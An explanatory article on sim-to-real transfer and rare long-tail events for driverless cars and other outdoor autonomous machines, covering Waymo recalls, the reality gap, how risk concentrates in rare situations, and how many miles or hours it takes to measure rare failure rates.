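# Sim-to-real transfer and long-tail events in outdoor autonomous machines

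## What are outdoor autonomous machines, sim-to-real transfer and long-tail events?

On 20 April 2026, an empty driverless taxi came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas, detected water it might not be able to cross, and drove on at reduced speed, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Floodwater from Salado Creek swept the car away, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026).

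The taxi is an outdoor autonomous machine, meaning a vehicle or robot that moves through open surroundings and chooses its own actions, with nobody at the controls. Other examples are mine trucks, tractors, drones, delivery robots, walking robots and mowers. Developers increasingly train and test these machines in simulation, where a mile costs little and a crash injures nobody, before releasing them into uncontrolled environments. Sim-to-real transfer means training a machine's behaviour in a simulator and then running it on the real machine. The long tail consists of the many kinds of situation that are individually rare, such as a flooded 40 mph road, but together occur regularly.

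### The machines and their surroundings

These machines work in quite different places. A mine truck hauls ore on roads that the mine's operator built and closed to the public. A tractor may spend a whole day in one field, and a robot mower in one garden, where a child or a hedgehog may be lying in the grass. Delivery robots share the pavement with pedestrians. Drones must deal with wind, wires and birds, and walking robots can cross ground that wheeled machines cannot. Driverless cars meet the most strangers, and at the highest speeds. Most of the published work on rare events is about them.

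Outdoor autonomous machines all work in less controlled conditions than a robot arm in a factory cell. The arm stands on a flat floor behind a fence, under constant light. Parts arrive in the positions it was programmed for, and only a few trained people may open the gate. Outdoors, rain affects both camera images and tyre grip. The ground is often unmapped, and it changes. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a survey of simulation in robot learning, points out that wheeled and legged robots meet debris and unpredictable changes in surface and friction, and that simplified models cannot fully capture the turbulence a drone flies through.

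The people around these machines have had no training or warning, and the survey describes their behaviour as dependent on context and often irrational. Animals matter too. In 2026, experts reviewing a draft United Nations regulation on automated driving considered a proposal to count animals among "other road users", and noted that the draft already treated them as relevant to operation, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle rules. Besides driving, a human driver deals with whatever the designers left out. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that removing the driver greatly widens the range of safety concerns, above all in an open world of this sort.

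### From sensor readings to actions

Most of these machines repeat four jobs many times a second. Sensing turns camera images, laser or radar echoes and position signals into an estimate of what is nearby. Prediction estimates where those things will go next, planning picks a path and a speed, and control converts the plan into steering, braking or motor torque. Some newer systems combine several of these jobs in one neural network that maps sensor readings almost directly to actions.

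A fault in any of these jobs can spoil the result. In San Antonio, the sensing worked but the choice to continue was wrong. *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), by Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the taxis in both cases, describes an earlier case in which prediction failed. On 11 December 2023, in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a backwards-facing pickup that sat at an angle across a centre turn lane and a traffic lane. A Waymo taxi's software mispredicted where the pickup would go, and the taxi hit it. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo taxi hit the same pickup.

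A machine's policy is the rule that turns sensor readings into actions. Engineers can write it by hand or have a computer learn it. Aljalbout and colleagues define a policy more exactly, as a mapping from beliefs to actions. A belief is a probability distribution over possible states of the world, which the machine updates from its past observations and actions because it can't observe the true state directly. Learning a policy means searching for the one with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. For a delivery robot, the reward might rise with progress along the route and fall steeply with any collision.

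### What a simulator computes

A simulator moves an artificial world forward in short time steps. Each step starts from the action the policy has just chosen and the current state, which holds the positions and speeds of the machine and everything around it. The simulator calculates the forces from motors, gravity, air and contact with the ground, then integrates the equations of motion to find where everything will be at the end of the step. It moves the other actors by rules the programmers gave them. Finally, it computes what the machine's sensors would register in the new state and passes those readings to the policy, which returns the next action.

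A simulation's accuracy depends partly on the length of its time steps. A car that brakes from 20 metres per second at a steady 5 metres per second squared should stop in 40 metres. Euler's method, the simplest method of integration, keeps the speed constant within each step, at the value it had when the step began. With steps of a tenth of a second, the simulated car needs 41 metres to stop. With steps of a hundredth, it needs 40.1 metres, but the computer does ten times the work. Aljalbout and colleagues describe the same trade-off between accuracy and computing time, and note that small errors of this kind can add up over a long task. Developers accept the trade-off because current simulators can run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors and repeat experiments in a way that is impossible in the real world.

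A simulation of this kind is closed-loop, meaning that the machine's actions change what happens next, unlike in a replayed log. Suppose an engineer feeds the recording from the first Phoenix taxi to a corrected version of the software. The replay can show whether the new version predicts the pickup's motion properly, but not whether it avoids the collision, because the recording continues from where the old software had put the car even if the new software brakes. This is roughly why Aljalbout and colleagues argue that fixed test datasets cannot do for robotics what they did for image recognition.

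A recording can still be used to build a closed-loop simulation. In *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) break a recorded drive into manoeuvres and fit a curve to each vehicle's motion. Software can then convert the result into a scenario, which describes a course of events, the surroundings and the other actors. A simulator can run that scenario with the machine free to act.

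### The reality gap and the performance gap

No simulator matches the world exactly. Aljalbout and colleagues call the difference between the simulated environment and the real one the "reality gap". Its main parts are a dynamics gap and a perception gap. The dynamics gap is the average difference between what would happen next in the simulator and in the world, taken over the situations and actions that occur in reality. The perception gap applies the same comparison to sensor readings. Actuation and the design of the machine add further differences. For example, a battery's voltage sags under load and the motors lose torque, an effect that most simulators leave out.

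The performance gap is the absolute difference between a given policy's expected score in simulation and its expected score in reality. The two gaps need not grow or shrink together. A policy that tolerates slippery ground may do equally well in simulation and reality even if the simulator has the friction wrong, so Aljalbout and colleagues say that successful transfer does not require a perfect simulator. But training can also produce a policy that scores well only because it exploits an error in the simulated physics, and this policy may be dangerous on a real machine.

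Under this definition, a policy that fails as often in reality as in simulation has a performance gap of zero. A small gap is therefore evidence that the simulator is useful for that policy, but not that the machine is safe.

### Three uses of "long tail"

Liu and Feng (2022) observed in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that people in the field often discuss the "long-tail challenge" without clearly defining it. People use the phrase for at least three different things, and arguments about it go wrong when a speaker switches from one meaning to another.

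The most familiar use of "long-tail events" is for rare objects and conditions. Ed Olson, chief executive of the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew (2026) the example of a shimmering orb somewhere other than a dance floor. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman describes stop signs he has seen at naval air stations that make drivers give way to crossing jet fighters. Most examples are more ordinary, such as floodwater on a fast road. The chains and gates across roadways that vehicles running earlier Waymo software hit, which led to the recall in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, are arguably another example.

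Rare combinations of ordinary things are harder to list in advance. The Phoenix collisions involved a pickup, a tow truck and a turn lane, all of them ordinary. Koopman gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross, and go. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole up, the car should stop and stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round. Any decent training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but the right action depends on how they are combined. The number of combinations grows very fast. Ten features of a street scene, each with five common values, give almost ten million combinations.

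A rare failure is a bad outcome that seldom happens, such as a crash, a fall or a mower blade touching a foot. It can occur in a common situation, as when a car that turns left many times a day misjudges one ordinary left turn in a million. The machine may also handle a rare situation, such as the shimmering orb, without failing. Liu and Feng focus mostly on what they call safety-critical events, which include near misses as well as crashes because near misses also provide information about how to drive.

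The claim that rare situations make up most of the remaining risk refers to rare objects, conditions and combinations of these. The rarity of crashes doesn't support it, because any reasonably good machine crashes rarely, whether it hits common objects or unusual ones.

Koopman defines an edge case as anything that the training data lacks or under-represents, however common it is in the world. His team once found a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data had included neither rain nor construction zones. This definition is useful to engineers because it helps them decide what data to collect next. But Koopman also holds that a machine that makes a mistake has by definition met an edge case, unless its equipment was defective. That makes the claim about rare situations automatically true, so no field record could count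 against it. Testing the claim requires measuring rarity by how often a situation occurs where the machine works, which is the sense of "rare" used from here on.

### Known but rare, and never thought of

Rarity is also different from novelty. ISO 21448, the standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles, deals with this distinction. Its draft text, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2021), covers hazards that arise although no component has broken, such as when the system perceives its surroundings wrongly or copes badly with variation in its sensor readings. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes how the standard sorts the scenarios within a vehicle's operating conditions into four areas, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know of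 them. Developers then work to reduce the risk from the hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown.

In drawings of the four areas, as Reichenbächer and colleagues stress, the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it. Size doesn't show how dangerous an area is, because risk also depends on how probable each scenario is and how much harm it does. A single known hazard can therefore pose more risk than a thousand unknown oddities.

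Many troublesome situations are known, so it seems too narrow to say that edge cases "are the unknowns", as Jeremy Carlson, an analyst at S&P Global Mobility, told Tech Brew. Sixteen days before the taxi went into the creek, another empty Waymo had to be pulled out of high water elsewhere in San Antonio, according to WPXI. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November 2026 because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Learner drivers study both lane closures and police hand signals. The backwards pickup is a better candidate for something nobody had thought of, though Waymo's account leaves open whether any of its engineers had ever imagined such a tow.

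Known and unknown situations need different remedies. Once developers know of a situation, they can write a test for it, estimate its risk and change the machine. For unknown situations, ISO 21448 calls for statistical evidence from testing that the remaining risk is low enough. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman argues that the machine also needs a way to detect that it has met something unexpected, so that it can stay safe even when it cannot identify what it has met.

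### Operating domain and exposure

A machine's operating domain, which engineers usually call its "operational design domain", is the set of places, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its operator allows it to run by itself. An operator can change the domain faster than it can change the machine's policy. On the day of the San Antonio flood, Waymo narrowed its taxis' domain, using weather-related controls and altered maps to keep them away from fast roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. It was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall. The domain therefore partly determines which conditions are rare. For a tractor whose operator runs it only in July, for example, ice is absent rather than rare.

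Exposure is the amount of operation over which one counts events, such as miles for a car, flight hours for a drone or missions for a delivery robot. ISO's draft gives one accident per a given number of kilometres as an example of how to state a tolerable level of risk. Calling an event rare means little without stating the exposure. If a situation occurs once in a million miles and each taxi drives 50,000 miles a year, one taxi would meet it about once in twenty years. A fleet of 3,791 taxis, the number in the flood recall, would meet it about 190 times a year, or roughly every other day.

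A hazard often needs both a triggering condition, such as rain that blurs a camera, and a scenario in which the resulting error can do harm, such as a flooded lane ahead. Multiplying the rates of the two underestimates exposure if they tend to occur together. For example, if blurring rain falls during one mile in a hundred and a flooded lane appears once in 100,000 miles, multiplying gives one coincidence in ten million miles. Because floods come with heavy rain, the true rate could be close to one in 100,000 miles, a hundred times higher. ISO 21448 therefore requires developers to account for the dependence between condition and scenario when they use exposure to argue that the risk is low.

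## Why would rare situations make up most of the risk?

Exposure is one of the quantities that determine a machine's risk, meaning the harm it does on average per mile or per hour of operation. To calculate the risk, an engineer divides everything the machine can meet into kinds of situation and adds up what each kind contributes:

risk = sum over all kinds of situation of (frequency × chance of failure × harm)

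The total risk is a sum over kinds of situation. Each kind contributes how often the machine meets it, multiplied by the probability that the machine then goes wrong and by the average damage when it does. Saying that rare situations make up most of the risk means that kinds with very low frequencies together contribute more than half of this sum.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) splits the chance of failure into the probability that the vehicle behaves dangerously in a scenario and the probability that a collision follows. For example, a taxi that brakes late for a cyclist may still stop in time. Lasting conditions such as fog need a different calculation because a car can drive through fog for an hour rather than encountering it once. For fog, the engineer multiplies the share of driving time spent in it by the rate of dangerous behaviour in fog and the probability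 that a collision follows.

How often a situation arises depends partly on the machine. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) describes a study by de Gelder and colleagues that estimated these frequencies from experienced human drivers following a prescribed route, and objects that exposure to a situation cannot be independent of the automated system. For example, a taxi that brakes abruptly will more often have another car dangerously close behind it. In *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) note that people avoid some situations by habit. They imagine an emergency-braking system that handles obstacles in tight curves badly. If drivers usually slow down for such curves, years of crash data might never reveal the problem, but a machine that took the curves faster would encounter it.

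### What remains after developers fix the common failures

Rare situations could make up most of the risk because developers find and fix common failures first. A failure that happens once in 10,000 miles turns up about a hundred times in a million test miles, so developers notice it, reproduce it and fix it. A failure that happens once in a billion miles will probably not turn up at all in that testing. As developers fix the common failures, the rare ones make up a growing share of those left.

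Suppose a driverless car meets one ordinary situation per mile, and every failure does the same harm. The car also faces a thousand rare kinds of situation, each occurring once in 100 million miles, so together they account for one encounter in 100,000. The table shows what happens over two rounds of improvement to the car.

| Version of the car | Chance of failure in an ordinary situation | Chance of failure in a rare one | Ordinary failures per billion miles | Rare failures per billion miles | Rare share of failures |
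|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early prototype | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Common failures fixed | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 91% |
| Better at unfamiliar situations too | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 9% |

After developers fix the common failures, the rare ones still occur 1,000 times per billion miles, but their share of all failures rises from 1% to 91%. Progress is then slow, because completely fixing one kind of rare failure prevents only one of the remaining 1,100 failures per billion miles, or about 0.1%.

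The last row has just as many rare situations as the others, but they cause only 9% of failures there. Ordinary situations outnumber rare ones by 100,000 to one, so rare ones cause most failures only if the car is more than 100,000 times as likely to fail in them. A car that fails in one ordinary situation in ten million would have to fail in more than one rare situation in a hundred. Whether rare situations make up most of the risk therefore depends on how badly the machine handles what it has not seen, as well as on how rare those situations are.

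A detector will probably do badly in rare situations. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023) note in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that some kinds of object appear so seldom in a dataset that a detector may never learn to recognise them as accurately as common ones. According to Liu and Feng, standard methods for correcting such an imbalance usually handle ratios below a thousand to one, but the ratio in safety-critical perception often exceeds a million to one.

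An unfamiliar situation is not necessarily a difficult one. Abrecht and colleagues point out that a network may correctly classify something it has never seen before. Even if it mistakes a new road sign for a different one, the error is harmless if both signs mean stop. People learn to drive in less than a hundred hours, as Liu and Feng observe, so they can evidently cope with rare situations without having practised each one.

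A developer can also make failure less likely in many kinds of rare situations at once, without knowing what those situations are. Koopman says robotaxi companies do this by having the car contact a remote human assistant when it is uncertain. This works only if the car detects that it needs help, and he warns that learned systems tend to be overconfident in these cases. The assistant also needs time to understand the scene. If a power cut leaves many taxis needing help at once, there could be too few assistants.

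Developers can tell whether a car fails often in rare situations long before it has met every kind. In ten million miles, the car in the table would meet about a hundred rare situations, mostly of different kinds. It would fail in about ten of them if its chance of failure were one in ten, and probably in none if the chance were one in a thousand. To tell these two rates apart, developers would also need to record the rare encounters that went well, which crash reports leave out.

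DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* extends the argument to autonomous vessels, drones and robots, and argues that their failures tend to occur in unusual combinations of starting conditions, sensor noise and surroundings. In one of its simulated case studies, a car using adaptive cruise control follows another, and the failures occurred in a small region near the boundary of the tested conditions. But the researchers started with conditions that a simpler model had already classed as safe, which would have excluded the more obvious failures. The case study therefore shows the same selection as the table, and is weaker evidence about which situations cause failures on real roads.

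### Light tails and heavy tails

Fixing the problems found in testing reduces risk less when the risk is spread across more kinds of rare event. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a set of slides for a NASA workshop, compares two cars that each encounter an unsafe surprise once every million miles. One car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each of which occurs once in 100 million miles. After a billion miles of testing, it has encountered each kind about ten times, and with luck its developers have fixed them all. The other car faces 100,000 kinds, each of which occurs once in 100 billion miles. It encounters only about 1% of them in a billion miles, and fixing all of these increases the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to just 1.01 million.

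The car with 100 recurring kinds of surprise has a light tail, while the car that keeps meeting new kinds has a heavy one. Their records would look much the same early in testing. Even with only 100 equally frequent kinds, there is a 63% chance that the first ten surprises will all be different, so a developer might easily conclude that the variety is endless. The two cars are easy to tell apart by the hundredth surprise, when the light-tailed car will have had about 37 repeats and the heavy-tailed car most likely none.

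It is less clear which of the two cars resembles a real one. In 2018 Koopman put a question mark after the words "Heavy Tail Distribution" on the slide that applied the idea to the real world. He has since become more confident, and now calls the number of edge cases infinite for practical purposes. He thinks that catching enough of them to make the remaining risk acceptable is "easily a decade away", if anyone can do it at all. He bases this mainly on the variety of the world and on robotaxi incidents in the news, but a count of how often surprises repeat would be stronger evidence.

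With a heavy tail, fixing a rare kind of failure may not reduce the total risk. Fixing one rare kind in the table prevents one failure per billion miles. If the new software also makes ordinary failures 1% more common, from 100 to 101 per billion miles, the total stays the same. Koopman, Kane and Black call a new bug that arrives with a fix "fault reinjection", and say that ruling it out by field testing alone would mean resetting the mileage count to zero after every repair. Abrecht and colleagues describe a similar tension in training, where emphasizing rare but critical cases can come at the expense of the bulk of the data.

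Surprises may also affect many vehicles in a fleet at the same time. Koopman, Kane and Black give the examples of extreme weather, Halloween costumes and the switch to daylight saving time. The risk sum is an average, so it is the same whether fifty taxis each meet a separate flood over ten years or all meet the same flood on one evening. The second case is worse in practice, because all fifty taxis may fail before anyone can correct the software.

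Statisticians use "heavy tail" in a related but different way, for distributions in which the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. Ahn and Kim (2025), in *Data-Driven Sequential Sampling for Tail Risk Mitigation*, apply this to the size of a loss. They assume that, for very large losses, the probability of a loss x times larger shrinks by a factor of x to the power 1/β, where β measures how heavy the tail is. If β is one half, a loss ten times larger is a hundred times less likely, however large the loss one starts from. (Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, fit a power law to something else again, the variability of how people and automated vehicles drive.)

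Ahn and Kim cite Koopman's 2018 work to support the view that safety-critical events have heavy-tailed losses, but his argument was about the number of kinds of surprise. A machine can have many kinds of surprise without any large losses. For example, a robot mower might damage a flower bed in thousands of odd ways, with no loss greater than the value of the flowers.

### The curse of rarity

Rarity also makes learning harder, which is one reason the chance of failure stays high. Liu and Feng call this the "curse of rarity".

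A neural network learns through many small adjustments to its parameters. At each step, the training software takes a batch of examples and calculates how changing each parameter would alter the network's score on each example. It averages these results to estimate the gradient, the direction in which to move the parameters. Suppose that only one example in a million is safety-critical, and that the ordinary examples push the parameters in directions that cancel out on average. All of the useful signal then comes from the critical examples. But within any one batch, the ordinary pushes don't cancel exactly, and the remainder can be much larger than the signal.

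Liu and Feng turn this into a theorem about variance, the usual measure of noise. Let Y be the push from one example on one parameter, and let ρ be the share of examples that are critical. The theorem compares two ways of estimating the gradient. One averages Y over all the examples, and the other counts every ordinary example as zero. Because the ordinary pushes average zero, both methods give the same answer in expectation, μ. Liu and Feng then assume that the size of a push, measured by Y², is independent of whether the example is critical. The mean of Y² over the critical examples alone, with the rest set to zero, is then ρ times its mean over all examples, which gives:

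variance with critical examples only = ρ × mean(Y²) − μ² ≤ ρ × (mean(Y²) − μ²) = ρ × variance with all examples

The inequality holds because ρ is less than one. If one example in a million is critical, using all the examples gives at least a million times the variance of using only the critical ones. The bound is inversely proportional to ρ, so halving the share of critical examples doubles the bound. Liu and Feng say that the variance grows "exponentially" with rarity because they define rarity as the negative logarithm of ρ.

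The argument relies heavily on the independence assumption, which implies that a dull mile of motorway typically changes the parameters as much as a near-crash does. Liu and Feng argue that this is roughly true at the start of training, when the parameters are random, and that their conclusion does not strictly require it. Later in training, when the network handles ordinary driving well, ordinary examples should change the parameters less, and the noise should fall.

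Suppose one example in a million is critical, and every critical example gives the same push. If ordinary examples push just as hard in random directions, the software needs about a trillion examples before the signal is as large as the noise. If ordinary examples give no push at all, it needs only about a million, which include one critical example on average. The curse is therefore much milder without noise from ordinary examples, but it persists. Discarding ordinary examples removes their noise but doesn't produce more critical ones, which become scarcer as the machine gets safer.

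Crashes alone are also a poor set of critical examples, because the theorem requires that the examples left out contribute nothing on average, and near misses contribute a great deal. Suppose a taxi hits a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van, and on another day brakes half a second earlier and misses. The crash lowers the score of braking late, and the near miss raises the score of braking early. A developer who files the near miss under ordinary driving loses half of that comparison and biases the estimate. Liu and Feng add that much of a crash recording may be uninformative, because nothing critical happens until another road user does something dangerous.

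This helps explain why the last failures are hard to train away, but it doesn't show that they occur in rare situations, since the curse of rarity applies equally to a rare mistake on an ordinary left turn. In the 2024 version of their paper, Liu and Feng say that the shape of the distribution, long-tailed or not, "is not essential".

Koopman's argument depends mostly on how the risk is spread across rare events. A developer who knows that the car misjudges one left turn in a million can simulate that turn a million times and overcome much of the noise. If there are 100,000 unknown kinds of surprise, however, the developer does not know what to simulate. Koopman, Kane and Black argue more generally that simulation can save a developer from waiting for rare events on the road but cannot identify which ones matter.

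### Frequent mild errors

The table treats every failure as equally harmful, but real failures differ enormously in severity. Abrecht and colleagues note that rare, severe events can affect safety as much as frequent, milder ones. Frequent, mild failures can also do more total damage than rare ones. Suppose the car also scrapes a bumper once every 50,000 miles, at $2,000 each time. The rare failures, at one per million miles, would have to cost $40,000 each on average to do as much damage. Rear-end collisions, many of them gentle, were the most frequent type in the reports from California's test fleets between 2014 and 2017, according to *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*.

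It is unclear whether a measure of risk should add scraped bumpers and deaths together. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes a separate limit for each level of severity, which avoids setting a price on a life. Rare situations might account for most of the deaths while ordinary ones account for most of the scrapes, so anyone who claims that rare situations make up most of the risk should say which harm they mean.

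Training often doesn't account for how much harm an error could cause. Abrecht and colleagues explain that standard loss functions, which score a network's errors during training, weight every example equally. Mistaking a person for road surface then counts no more than mistaking a bus for a truck. Developers can correct this by giving dangerous errors more weight or by including more examples in which such errors matter.

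### How finely to divide situations

A more awkward objection is that how rare a situation is depends on which situations are counted as the same. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) defines categories of scenario by combinations of tags, such as "leading vehicle" and "driving slower", and estimates how many times per hour a car meets each combination. Every extra tag, such as one for dusk or wet leaves, makes each category narrower and rarer. With enough tags, no two miles of driving are alike and every failure happens in a rare situation. The developer could instead merge the thousand rare kinds in the table into one called "something unusual". A fleet the size of Waymo's in the flood recall, with each taxi driving 50,000 miles a year, would then meet "something unusual" about five times a day.

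Dividing situations differently moves failures between categories without changing the true total risk. But it changes the share of risk that belongs to rare kinds, and it can change whether a machine passes a test. Under the proposed pass-fail criteria, no single functional scenario (a broad type of situation) may cause events of a given severity above a set rate. Suppose that limit is ten failures per billion miles. In the middle row of the table, each rare kind causes one failure and passes, while ordinary driving causes 100 and fails, although it accounts for only 9% of the total. If the developer splits ordinary driving into twenty equal scenarios, each causes five failures and everything passes, even though the car still fails 1,100 times per billion miles.

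Finer division can nevertheless improve an estimate. Where the risk looks high, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* calls for either cautious assumptions or a breakdown into sub-scenarios. Suppose heavy rain falls in one mile in a thousand, and the car fails one time in ten where water covers the lane but once in a million elsewhere in the rain. An engineer who assumes the worst rate for all heavy rain will predict one failure in 10,000 miles. If water covers the lane in only one rainy mile in a thousand, splitting the category brings the estimate to about one failure in ten million miles.

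For repair, it is probably most useful to count situations as one kind if a single fix handles them all. A flooded road in San Antonio and a flooded underpass in Phoenix at night are one kind if teaching a taxi to avoid the first also keeps it out of the second. Koopman, Kane and Black warn that software which passes a set of tests may still fail in situations that differ only subtly from those tests, which would mean that a fix often covers only a narrow range of situations. On this definition, the weight of the tail depends on the machine as well as on the world. Koopman's 100,000 kinds of surprise could shrink to 100 for a car if each fix covered a thousand related situations.

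## How much operation does it take to meet and measure rare events?

A fleet can learn about a rare event only by operating long enough to encounter it, or long enough that not encountering it is evidence that it is rare. Showing that a failure is rarer than some limit takes the least operation. Measuring its rate to within 20% takes about thirty times as much, and encountering every kind of unexpected event may take longer than any fleet will ever run.

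### The rule of three

Suppose a machine fails at a constant rate of r per mile, and each mile is independent of the others. The probability of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, one sets this probability to 5%:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n

The rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after n miles without a failure. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one fleet in twenty would get through n miles without a failure. A developer with a million failure-free miles can claim, with 95% confidence, a rate of at most three failures per million miles. The true rate may be far lower, but showing that would take more failure-free miles.

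The rule depends on the assumption that miles are independent. A thousand taxis driving in one city through a dry summer accumulate miles quickly, but those miles provide no evidence about floods.

*Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock, contains the best-known calculation of this kind and was published in 2016 by RAND, an American research institute. It uses the 2013 death rate on US roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles, to calculate how far driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show that their death rate was no higher. The rule of three gives 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

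The distance needed depends on the confidence required. Showing that a vehicle matches the human fatality rate takes 64 million miles without a fatality at 50% confidence, a level Kalra and Paddock say the car industry sometimes accepts for components, and 422 million at 99%. More common events need much less driving. About 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would show, with 95% confidence, that a vehicle matches the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

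If one death occurs during the test, the 95% upper limit on the death rate rises from 3/n to 4.74/n, and the distance needed to make the same claim increases to 435 million miles. With two deaths, it increases to 578 million.

### Measuring a rate, or an improvement in it

Most people want to know more than an upper limit on the failure rate. To estimate the rate itself, a developer has to see failures, and the estimate becomes more precise as their number grows. If the expected number of deaths is x, chance alone typically moves the count up or down by about √x, so the 95% margin of error, as a share of the rate, is about 1.96/√x. Reducing that margin to 20% takes 96 deaths. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that number.

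Demonstrating a modest improvement is just as slow. Suppose driverless cars cause 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and driverless cars about 43. A count of 43 typically varies by six or seven in either direction by chance, so a gap of 11 is only just large enough to be convincing. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a test of this length has only a 50% chance of detecting the improvement. Raising that chance to 80% takes 11 billion miles. If the improvement were only 5%, an 80% chance of detecting it would take 215 billion miles.

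Large improvements are much easier to detect. If a fleet's true death rate were 80% below the human rate, driving about 580 million miles would give an 87% chance of showing that its rate is lower, based on exact probabilities for small counts. Two deaths or fewer over that distance would be enough to show this, and the fleet would have 1.3 on average.

A few hundred million driverless miles can be compared with the trillions that people drive, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the smaller record. Waymo demonstrates this with 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million driverless miles. Once the human record exceeds 100 million miles, making it larger barely changes the margin of error.

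In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2025) points out that two pairs of researchers (Butler and Finelli, and Littlewood and Strigini) had reached the same conclusion in aerospace almost a quarter of a century before RAND. He was replying to Koopman, who had called the RAND paper dated. Ladkin does not consider its questions or calculations dated, and adds that Bayesian methods, which start from a prior belief about the rate, would give similar answers.

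Fleets have grown since Kalra and Paddock wrote. At that time, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by themselves in six years. Waymo's taxis, their successors, drove at least 92 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, a fleet would cover 275 million miles in about eighteen months but would need more than forty years to cover 8.8 billion. The RAND paper's main conclusion was that developers could not drive these distances before releasing the cars to the public. Waymo's mileage doesn't contradict that conclusion, because the company accumulated most of those miles while carrying passengers.

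### Hours instead of miles

The same calculation works for mine trucks or tractors, with hours in place of miles. Suppose the operator of an off-road fleet wants to show that dangerous failures happen no more than once in a million hours. By the rule of three, the fleet must run for 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. If 100 machines each work 4,000 hours a year, that takes 7.5 years.

| What the operator wants to show | Road deaths, benchmark 1.09 per 100 million miles | Off-road failures, benchmark one per million hours | Time for 100 off-road machines |
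|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the benchmark, with no failure | 275 million miles | 3 million hours | 7.5 years |
| The same, with one failure | 435 million miles | 4.7 million hours | 12 years |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the benchmark | 8.8 billion miles | 96 million hours | 240 years |
| A true improvement of 20%, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion miles | 124 million hours | 309 years |

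A figure of 4,000 hours a year suits a machine that works around the clock for much of the year. But 100 tractors that each work 600 hours a year would need 50 years to complete the 3 million hours.

Few off-road fleets are likely to keep the same machines and software for even 7.5 years. Developers therefore try to reduce the number of trials they need, for example by simulating dangerous cases more often than they occur in the field and then correcting the results for the difference in frequency.

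### How many kinds of event remain unseen?

So far the calculations have treated all failures as one kind of event. A developer who wants to fix rare failures also needs to know how many kinds of situation the fleet has not yet met. If a kind of situation occurs once in 100 million miles, the chance of not meeting it in n miles is e^(−n/100 million). For the thousand such kinds in the earlier example, the expected number still unseen is 1,000 times this probability:

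| Miles driven | Kinds still unseen, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 905 |
| 100 million | 368 |
| 271 million | 66 |
| 691 million | 1 |

After 271 million miles, all but 66 kinds of event have appeared, but the last few take hundreds of millions more miles to appear. This case is favourable because all the kinds are equally common. If half of them occurred once in 10 million miles and half once in a billion, about 381 would remain unseen after 271 million miles, nearly all from the rarer half. In Koopman's heavy-tailed example, a car faces 100,000 kinds of event that each occur once in 100 billion miles, and more than 99,700 would remain unseen after the same distance.

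Meeting a situation a few times also doesn't show how reliably the machine handles it. After 271 million miles, the fleet has met each of the thousand kinds 2.7 times on average. Three encounters without a failure rule out only a chance of failure above 63%. Showing that the chance is below 1% for one kind takes about 300 such encounters, or 30 billion miles. The developer can say far more about all the kinds together, because the fleet has had about 2,700 rare encounters in total. If it failed in none of them, its average chance of failure across all kinds is probably below about 0.1%. That average could still include a few kinds in which the machine always fails.

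In practice nobody knows how many kinds there are or how often each occurs. The Good-Turing estimate avoids the problem. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. It gives the chance that the next event will be of a new kind:

chance that the next event is new ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ total events seen

To see why this works, suppose we remove one event from the record. It would be new to someone who had seen all the others only if its kind appeared once in the full record. The share of such events is therefore a good estimate of how often the next event will be of a new kind.

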